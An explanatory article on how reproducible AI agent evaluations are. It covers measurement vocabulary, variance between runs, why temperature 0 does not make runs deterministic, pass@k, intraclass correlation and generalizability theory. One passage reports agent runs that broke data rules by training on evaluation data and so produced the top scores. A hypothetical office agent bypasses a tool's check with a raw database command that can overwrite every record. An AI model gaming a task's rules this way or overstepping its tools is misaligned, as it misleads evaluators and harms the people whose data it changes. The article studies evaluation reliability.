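# Reproducibility of AI agent evaluations across runs, environments and operators

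## What an agent evaluation measures and what it means to reproduce it

An agent evaluation tests a language model that can act as well as write. The tester gives the model a task and some tools, such as a file editor or a database connection, lets it work over several steps, and scores what it did. The result is usually a number. For example, the agent might complete 82% of its tasks or do damage in 3% of them. Others then rely on that number, including companies that want to deploy the agent and researchers who want to compare it with another. The evaluation is reproducible if they would get roughly the same number on another day, on their own machines, and with their own staff running it.

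Reproducibility becomes urgent when people use a result to change what an agent is allowed to do. Suppose a tester finds that an agent works just as well without its most powerful tool. Every user of the agent should remove the tool if that finding holds generally. But if it depends on the test machine or the wording of one instruction, a firm that removes the tool may be left with an agent that can no longer do its job, or one that finds another way to do the damage the change was meant to prevent.

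### One trial, step by step

A hypothetical office agent handles routine changes to the personnel records of a 400-person firm, which are all kept in one database. It has three tools. One searches for an employee by name, one edits a single personnel record, and one runs any command on the whole database. In the task, a manager tells the agent that Anna Lind in the warehouse has moved to 14 Harbour Street and asks it to update her address.

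A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through the scaffold, or harness, the software that builds its context, offers it tools, runs its calls and determines when to stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. The model receives tool definitions and outputs a structured call, the host software executes the call, and the result can influence the model's next step.

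Before the trial starts, the tester restores a fresh copy of the database, so that nothing from earlier trials remains. The scaffold assembles the context from standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the manager's request. The model calls the search tool with the name Lind. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context. There are two Anna Linds, one in accounts and one in the warehouse. The model picks the warehouse record and calls the single-record editor with the new address. The editor returns an error because it requires a postcode, which the request did not include.

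The model may now stop and ask the manager for the postcode, or it may use the database tool to write a command that bypasses the editor. If the command selects the warehouse record by its number, only that record changes. If it selects everyone named Anna Lind, the accountant's address changes too. If the model leaves out the condition, the addresses of all 400 employees change. The trial ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches the scaffold's step limit, perhaps 20.

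The scorer, which may be a script, a person or another language model, turns what happened into a result. Here a script could check that the warehouse record now shows Harbour Street. But that check alone would pass the trial in which the agent gave everyone at the firm the Harbour Street address, including Anna Lind. To catch that error, the script must also compare the other 399 records with a copy made before the trial. So the evaluation needs two scores, one for task success and one for harm, and somebody has to decide which changes count as harm.

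A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A run is one pass through every task of the evaluation, with one trial per task, so five runs of a 50-task office test make 250 trials. The environment is all the systems, data and tools the agent acts on during a task, and the machine resources behind them. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up, runs and scores the evaluation, but the word also refers to whoever deploys the agent. Surapani and colleagues use it in the deployment sense, for the organisation that selects the model and tools, sets policies and supplies credentials. The tester and the deployer are often different organisations, which is a major reason to ask whether results can be reproduced.

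### Why an agent's results vary

A model can give different answers to the same question because most systems choose each next piece of text partly at random. An agent makes such choices at every step, and each choice changes what it sees next. If each step has an independent 2% chance of sending the trial down a different path, about a third of 20-step trials will diverge at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Some of these divergences will change the score, but others won't, because there is more than one acceptable way to do a task such as updating an address.

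Much of the remaining variation comes from outside the model. A slow database may time out where a fast one returned a record. A scaffold that shortens long search results may drop the second Anna Lind from the context, and the model, which now sees only one match, edits the accountant's record. One operator allows 20 steps and another 50. The tools may also change, which is easier now that standards such as the Model Context Protocol give agents a common way to connect to them.

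Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from the US standards agency, provides direct evidence that this variation is large enough to matter. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often handled genuine faults such as time-outs but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from ordinary software. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

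An average score can hide the variation. An agent that succeeds in 70% of its trials on the 50 office tasks may fail the same 15 tasks in every run or a different 15 each time. The Princeton University researchers point out that only consistent failures permit a targeted remedy. For example, a firm can keep the agent away from 15 tasks it is known to fail.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

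All three words refer to getting the same result again, but different fields use them for different ways of doing so. Barba (2018) catalogued the usage for a workshop at the US National Science Foundation and found groups using terminologies "in utter contradiction with each other".

Metrology, the science of measurement, is probably the best place to start, because metrologists expect even a careful measurement to come out slightly different the second time. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines both repeatability and reproducibility as kinds of precision, meaning the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location all stay the same and the measurements are repeated over a short period. Reproducibility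 is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. According to the VIM's notes, the different systems may use different procedures, and a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical.

The international standard ISO 5725-1 is stricter on one point. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), reproducibility means different facilities, operators and equipment but the same method, on identical items. The standard treats repeatability and reproducibility as two extremes, the least and the most variability one should expect, with intermediate conditions in between. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes the relation between them from a textbook of analytical chemistry:

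s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of results within one laboratory, s_L² is the variance between laboratories, and s_R is the standard deviation of results across all laboratories. In an agent evaluation, operators take the place of laboratories. If one operator's repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and differences between operators have a standard deviation of 4, then results across operators have a standard deviation of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. An operator working alone can estimate the variation among its own runs but has no data on the variation between operators.

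Agent evaluations do not fit the standard exactly, because ISO confines it to methods that give results on a continuous scale, and a single trial of the office task either passes or fails. A success rate over a whole run comes closer. The standard also separates precision from trueness, the closeness of the average result to the true value, and this distinction also applies to agent evaluations. For example, the script that checks only the warehouse record could give every operator the same wrong answer. Real benchmarks have similar faults. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident about tasks they had solved.

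In computing, reproducing a result came to mean running the same software on the same data. Plesser traces this usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who held in 1992 that a clerk could judge whether it had worked. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, similarly defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, in many cases with near bitwise agreement. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same scientific question and each collect their own data, and generalizability as the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

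Claerbout's clerk would struggle to reproduce the office agent's results by rerunning the original code on the original database, because the model makes its random choices afresh and each rerun yields new data. That arguably makes a rerun a replication in the Academies' sense, even if the same person does it the same afternoon. Reproducibility in their sense would then cover only rescoring the saved records of old trials.

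The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which puts badges on papers whose results others have confirmed, took its terms from the VIM in 2016. It called a result "replicated" if a different team confirmed it using the authors' own artifacts (their code and data), and "reproduced" if a different team confirmed it after building everything independently. ACM then swapped the two words to match usage elsewhere in science, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The archived page for the old version, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, now pairs the heading "different team, different experimental setup" with a description of a team using the same setup, which suggests the terms are easy to confuse.

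| Vocabulary | Same people, same setup | Other people, original code and data | Other people, own setup or new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCGM | repeatability | no separate term | reproducibility |
| ISO | repeatability | no separate term | reproducibility, if the method stays the same |
| National Academies | replicability, if they collect new data | reproducibility | replicability |
| ACM, before the swap | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
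| ACM, since 2020 | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |

From here on, repeatability means agreement between results when the same operator repeats the test in the same setup. Reproducibility means agreement when the operator, the environment or the setup changes. These definitions roughly follow metrologists' usage and make the term replicability unnecessary here. The VIM advises stating the conditions, so a report that a result was reproduced should include what changed, for instance that a second operator ran the same office tasks on another firm's database. The National Academies committee suggests that it is often better to report the degree of agreement than a yes or no.

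### Least privilege and the reduced-permission test

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage that mistakes and attacks can do. Surapani and colleagues consider the principle well established, but they argue that agents strain the assumptions of classical security, because different parties may request a task, choose the action and hold the credentials. In the office, the manager wants one address changed, the scaffold holds a credential for the entire database, and the model chooses the command.

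Under least privilege, the office agent would have only the search tool and the single-record editor. A reduced-permission test measures how task success and harm change when the operator gives an agent less authority or steers it to use less. In the simplest design, the operator runs the same tasks with and without the database tool. In milder designs, the operator makes the tool read-only or only adds a warning to its description. If the tool is still available, the operator can also count how often the agent chooses a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would complete the task, which is called over-privileged selection. Published permission benchmarks measure this on a larger scale.

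Such a test usually supports the claims that harm falls and that task success does not. To support the first, the operator has to find a difference in harm. Failing to find a difference in success is not enough to support the second, because a small, noisy test will often find none even when one exists. The operator therefore has to fix a margin in advance, such as a loss of no more than 2 percentage points, and rule out any larger loss.

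Both claims are comparisons, so they can reproduce even when the success rates do not. Suppose one operator measures 90% success with the database tool and 89% without it, while another measures 70% and 69%. The success rates differ widely, but the claim about removing the tool holds for both. The National Academies committee allows for this, saying that when studies look for the effect of an intervention, the results to compare may be the type and size of the effect. But suppose the second operator had measured 70% and 50%, because many requests in that office arrive without a postcode and the agent cannot look one up without the tool. The claim would then fail in that office, however many times the first operator repeated the test in their own environment.

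There are four ways to decide whether to trust the result of an agent evaluation that someone else ran. The first is to repeat the test in the same setup until chance alone is unlikely to explain the score. The second is to vary the tasks, scaffolds and environments, and trust what holds across them. The third is to have operators who had no part in the original test obtain the result themselves. The fourth is for whoever is responsible for a deployment to test the agent there, and to accept or refuse each tool change for that deployment alone.

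## The case for more runs in one fixed setup

The simplest way to find out how far to trust an agent's score is to run the same test again. Supporters of this approach would freeze the model version, scaffold, tools, tasks and machines, run the whole evaluation several times, and publish the average and the spread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the reason as "One run is one draw." If a second run would have come out differently, a single score is a sample of one. A significance test comparing two single-run scores describes only those two runs, so it cannot establish that one method is better than the other.

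More runs in one fixed setup measure repeatability, which is weaker than reproducibility but has to be established first. An operator who doesn't know how much their own results vary between runs can't tell whether another operator's different result reflects more than that variation.

### What happens when nothing changes

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a score varies between runs of a fixed setup. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects on GitHub. The agent edits the code, and the project's automated tests check whether it has solved the problem. They ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, a fuller one whose developers had no part in the study. They also used two temperatures, a setting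 that controls how randomly a model picks its words, which made 12 configurations. Ten runs of each gave 60,000 trials.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
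| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 21.4% of the tasks in one run and 26.4% in another. Anyone who saw those scores attributed to two different agents would probably conclude that the second was better. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, which is well within this range.

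Averaging over 500 tasks removes much of the luck from a benchmark score, but a team that wants an agent for one job of its own is less protected from luck. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested six pairings of agent and model, 52 runs each, and scored the results by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. A team comparing two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

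The repeated runs also exposed rule-breaking. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A tester who ran the task once would have had about a 97% chance of missing the problem, and one who picked the highest-scoring of the 312 runs without checking would have picked a run that broke the rules.

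### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

At each step a model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Yet in the table above, the standard deviation is never smaller at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature. Where it is larger, the difference could be due to chance, because each figure comes from ten runs.

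The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Computing a token's score takes an enormous number of such additions. *LLM-42* (2026) explains why their order changes between runs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on demand, and the order of addition on the graphics processor varies with the batch size. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. The scores usually differ only in the last digit, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that this can change which token comes first when two are almost tied.

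The same request can produce different results because the user can't control which batch it lands in, even though the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. People often blame graphics processors for finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete, citing work by Horace He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the same lab's conclusion that batching also causes this problem on servers without graphics processors.

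Operators who run the model on their own machines can in principle eliminate the problem by using software whose results don't depend on the batch, but those who rent the model from a provider can't. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but they couldn't control which build of the model the provider used or how busy the server was.

A perfectly repeatable test may be worth little, because ten identical transcripts still give a tester only one draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this may only move the noise elsewhere. For example, on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of a correct answer might vary evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model would always get a question right if that chance had been above one half, and always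 wrong otherwise. This removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which no amount of repetition will reduce.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An operator who switched to 0 for repeatability would report results for a much weaker agent than the one people use.

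### How one token becomes a different outcome

Each step of a trial depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, this was typically the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. At both temperatures, the runs had usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript.

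In one of their cases, the task was to add a method to Django, a web framework, for stepping through the pages of a long list. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

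The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more, since a small difference has more steps to grow. That seems plausible, but their experiment didn't compare tasks by length. Both of their scaffolds kept the full history in the context. Many deployed scaffolds summarise or cut it, and we don't yet know whether that adds to the variation.

### Counting the best and the worst of several trials

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of the tasks on average, but the average doesn't show whether it solves the same ones in every run. Two other measures help show this: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

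Suppose a tester makes m trials of each of T tasks, and the agent solves task i in cᵢ of them. Then

pass@k = (1/T) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/T) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas go through every way of picking k of the m recorded trials. Pass@k counts the picks that contain at least one success, and pass^k the picks that contain nothing else.

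If the agent solved a task in 7 of 10 trials and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of those trials. Only three trials failed, so every pick contains a success, and the task adds 1 to the pass@5 sum. Only 21 of the picks contain five successes, so the task adds 21/252, or about 0.08, to the pass^5 sum. DeepSWE-preview averages 52.9% for pass@5 and 15.5% for pass^5 over all 500 tasks. It solves about 172 tasks in a typical run, about 265 at least once in five tries, and only about 78 in all five tries.

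If the agent had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% (1 − 0.656⁵) and pass^5 would be 0.5% (0.344⁵). If it always solved the same tasks, both would be 34.4%. The real figures lie between these extremes, so the agent almost always solves some tasks, almost never solves others, and succeeds on many in some runs but not in others.

The right measure depends on whether the user can tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can let the agent try five times and keep the version that passes, so pass@5 fairly describes what they will get. An office that asks an agent to change Anna Lind's address has no such test and makes the request once, so it should use pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. For harm, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one harmful trial among many, because a later success does not restore 400 overwritten addresses.

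Retries can help even at temperature 0, where one would expect them to be useless. The experiment's largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at that temperature.

### Splitting the variance

The mix of safe, hopeless and uncertain tasks can be expressed as a single number. The outcome of a trial, 1 for success and 0 for failure, varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, and the agent does not always do the same thing on the same task. Write σ_b² for the variance between tasks, meaning the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and σ_w² for the average variance within a task. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

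ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The hypothetical office agent that succeeds in 70% of its trials would have an ICC of 1 if it failed the same 15 of its 50 tasks in every run, and an ICC of 0 if it had a 70% chance of success on every task. Real agents are somewhere between. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identically configured runs of a coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed the formal check every time on 15 scenarios, failed it every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

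The run-to-run standard deviations in the table above also give a rough ICC. If the trials are independent, the variance of a run's score is σ_w² divided by the number of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, σ_w² is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with an average of 34.4% is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. So about half of the variance is within tasks, and the ICC is about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. Ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so these ICC estimates are no more precise than that.

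In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC directly. They ran 64 trials of each question with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (up to 5 steps) | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
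| 2 (5 to 10 steps) | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 (any number of steps) | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On the hardest questions, about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results came from differences between runs of the same question. On FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine information from several documents, eight models had intraclass correlations (ICCs) of about 0.50 to 0.74.

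The researchers also estimated that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials for the more structured tasks and after 32 or more for complex ones. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the ICC estimate fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64.

The formula behind these thresholds overestimates σ_b² when there are few trials. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate σ_b² from the spread of the question averages, but they don't subtract the σ_w²/m that noise in those averages adds to the spread. With the variances they report at 64 trials, this omission alone should raise the ICC estimate to about 0.40 with four trials, 0.35 with eight and 0.33 with sixteen. They found 0.382, 0.341 and 0.322, so most of the slow settling appears to come from the formula. A tester who subtracts σ_w²/m should get a roughly unbiased ICC from fewer trials, though it will still be imprecise if there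 are only 26 questions.

Their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises is also hard to accept. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77% with an ICC of 0.496, and GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an ICC of 0.735. GPT-5 was less consistent, but that does not make its higher accuracy an accident, since both averages come from 64 trials per question. The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks, and will be low for an ordinary agent if all the tasks are equally hard. Consistency and accuracy seem largely separate. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of 12 agents, four agents with accuracies of 22%, 28%, 62% and 75% all have the same score for consistent outcomes, 0.64.

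### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester who knows the run-to-run standard deviation can calculate how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size between two agents. The agents may be rival products, or the same office agent with and without its database tool.

Let s be the standard deviation between runs, the same for both agents, and r the number of runs of each. The average of r runs has variance s²/r, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of s√(2/r). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester calls a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of getting past that line, the true difference d must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So d must be at least 2.80 × s√(2/r), which rearranges to

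r ≥ 2 × (2.80 × s / d)²

With s = 1.5 points, the middle value that Bjarnason and colleagues found, and d = 2 points, this is 2 × 2.1², or 8.8, so the tester needs about 9 runs of each agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number to 36. At that difference, the tester would need only 8 runs of each agent if s were 0.7, as in the steadiest configuration in their experiment, and 51 if s were 1.8, as in the least steady.

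These numbers are for 500 tasks. On a suite of 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be about three times as large, and the tester would need nearly 90 runs of each agent to detect the same 2-point difference. Either way, the total is about 4,500 trials per agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that telling their pairings apart on a single task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They also found that taking the best rule-abiding result out of three attempts reliably improved the program a team ended up with, even though three attempts were too few to show which agent was better.

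### Do repeated trials say anything about new tasks?

All of this treats the tasks as given. Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the agent will do on tasks outside the benchmark, and ten trials of one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about that. If the agent fails the Anna Lind task because two employees share a name, it will tend to fail on later trials too. Statisticians use the term pseudo-replication for counting such repeats as independent.

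It is possible to say exactly how much the repeats are worth. Suppose the tester draws T tasks at random from all the tasks of interest and makes m trials of each, n = Tm trials altogether. The variance of the average score has two parts:

Var(average) = σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(Tm)

More trials per task shrink only the second part. Now write σ² for the total variance σ_b² + σ_w², so that σ_b² = ICC × σ² and σ_w² = (1 − ICC) × σ². Putting both terms over n gives

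Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [m × ICC + 1 − ICC] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If all n trials were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The bracket is the factor by which it is larger. The trials are therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

independent ones, which is the effective sample size. As m grows, n_eff approaches T/ICC and never passes it.

For the 50-task office suite, with ten trials per task and an ICC of 0.6, the 500 trials give about as much information as 500/6.4, or 78, independent trials. Running a hundred trials per task would raise that figure only to about 83. Counting every trial as independent can therefore make a result look much more precise than it is. On Level 1 of GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 questions, for 3,392 trials in all, and got an average of 22.7%. A formula earlier in their paper counts every trial as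 independent, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.4 points. The interval in their results table is ±8.7 points, close to what 93 independent trials would give.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model scores the agent's work. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same answer by the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Repeated ratings from one model are therefore a poor substitute for ratings from a second judge.

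With a fixed budget, the tester should therefore add tasks first, and add trials per task only when the tasks run out. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. If the tester has 400 trials, running four on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than running 40 on each of 10. Miller shows that the benefit of repeating trials fades quickly. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two trials per question cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one trial, and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

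Supporters of more runs can fairly reply that the test sometimes includes every task of interest. If a firm's office agent only does 50 kinds of job and the firm tests all 50, it isn't sampling from a larger set. Variance between tasks then adds no error, and the power calculation above is the right one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this for cases such as a driving test with published questions, but thinks most evaluations are meant to measure an ability beyond the questions asked.

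Their other reply is that most evaluations are comparisons, and in a comparison much of the variance between tasks cancels. If both agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. The variance of the average difference is then

(ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m) / T

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-task variances of the two agents, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the true difference between them. If the agents find the same tasks hard, ω² is small and extra trials help a great deal. Wang measured these quantities for many pairs of models and found that the within-task noise was typically the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that reaches significance fell from about 11 points to between 2 and 4 when he compared the models task by task and averaged over repeated answers. On SWE-bench Verified,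 he compared two versions of a model that had started training from the same point. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the randomness of the answers, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error to about a quarter.

More runs may help less in reduced-permission tests than the similarity of the two agents suggests, because ω² is small only if the change affects all tasks about equally, and removing a tool often doesn't. Suppose an office agent needs its database tool for the tenth of its tasks that arrive without a postcode, and does equally well without it on the rest. If removing the tool turns certain success into certain failure on that tenth, the average loss is 10 points and ω² is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With 50 tasks, the standard error can't fall below √(0.09/50), about 4 points, even after a thousand runs. Wang's figures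 come from comparisons of models on whether they got the answer right, none of which involved removing a tool.

The flight-delay experiment shows that a precise result can still be narrow. After 52 runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka knew the average of each pairing unusually well. But when they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained, and one agent's advantage with a larger model could no longer be distinguished from noise.

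## The case for varying tasks, scaffolds and environments

Repeated runs in one setup measure how an agent performs in that setup only. A tester could run the 50 office tasks a thousand times with one scaffold and one firm's database, until the average hardly moved, and still not know how the agent performs with another scaffold or in another office. Supporters of varied testing would instead spread those trials over different tasks, scaffolds and machines.

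The effective sample size is a reason to vary tasks, since more trials of the same 50 tasks can't replace new ones. The same problem applies to scaffolds and environments. About fifty years ago, psychologists worked out how to treat all such conditions together.

### Generalizability theory

If a school ranks its pupils by an essay, each mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book to separate these influences. An analyst first decides what to rank, here the pupils. Each condition that could have been different, such as the question or the marker, is called a facet. The analyst then splits the variance in the marks into parts for the pupils, each facet, and each combination of them.

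Only some of these parts can change a ranking. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score has a main effect, which leaves the order of the models unchanged. The order may change if the scaffold's effect depends on the model, such as when it adds 10 points to one model's score and nothing to another's. This is called an interaction between model and scaffold.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agent leaderboards. Suppose every model attempts T tasks once in each of S scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient for ranking the models is then

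Eρ² = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/T + σ_MS²/S + σ_res²/(TS))

- σ_M² is the variance between models in their averages over all the tasks and scaffolds of interest. This is the signal.
- σ_MT² is the variance that arises because different models are good at different tasks. It averages out over more tasks.
- σ_MS² is the variance that arises because some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold. It averages out only over more scaffolds.
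- σ_res² is everything left over, including luck in the single trial. Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate that luck from three-way interactions, because their data rarely include two trials of the same combination.

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. At 0.15, most of the differences on a leaderboard come from the tasks and scaffolds the tester happened to use. The formula leaves out the general difficulty of tasks and quality of scaffolds because neither changes the order of models tested under the same conditions.

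A coefficient depends on the question being asked. Someone choosing a complete agent, with model and scaffold together, should count the differences between scaffolds as signal, which can make the coefficient much higher for the same data.

### Why more tasks reach a ceiling

As the number of tasks T grows, σ_MT²/T and σ_res²/(TS) shrink towards zero, while σ_M² and σ_MS²/S do not change. The coefficient therefore rises towards an upper limit of σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MS²/S).

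Some invented variances show how low that ceiling can be. Let the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the scaffold-specific advantages 4, the task-specific advantages 20, and the remainder 30. The four variances are then 36, 16, 400 and 900, and the coefficient takes these values:

| Tasks | 1 scaffold | 2 scaffolds | 5 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
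| 500 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Running the same 50 tasks in five scaffolds takes 250 trials per model and gives a more reliable ranking than running 500 tasks in one scaffold, which takes twice as many trials. With a fixed number of trials, however, using too many scaffolds makes the ranking less reliable. At 500 trials per model, the coefficient is 0.66 for one scaffold, 0.76 for two and 0.80 for five, but it falls to 0.76 for ten, because each scaffold then gets the same 50 tasks, too few for the task-specific advantages to average out. Setting up another scaffold also takes work that the trial count doesn't include.

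A reduced-permission test measures a difference instead of a ranking, but its standard error has the same kind of floor. Suppose the loss from removing the office agent's database tool varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with unlimited tasks, a test in one scaffold estimates the average loss with a standard error of at least 3 points. That is far too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Using five scaffolds would lower the floor to 1.3 points.

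### How reliable current leaderboards are

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 22 benchmarks. Nine come from a Princeton group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). These nine cover 29,923 trials of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on 1,117 tasks, counting a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks, and serve as a check. Because each trial either passes or fails, the researchers analyzed the logarithm of the odds of success, so their coefficients don't translate exactly into the stability of percentage scores.

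On the nine HAL benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the model figures by at most about 0.10, and only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could pass 0.75 that way.

The researchers also calculated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the models when used on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

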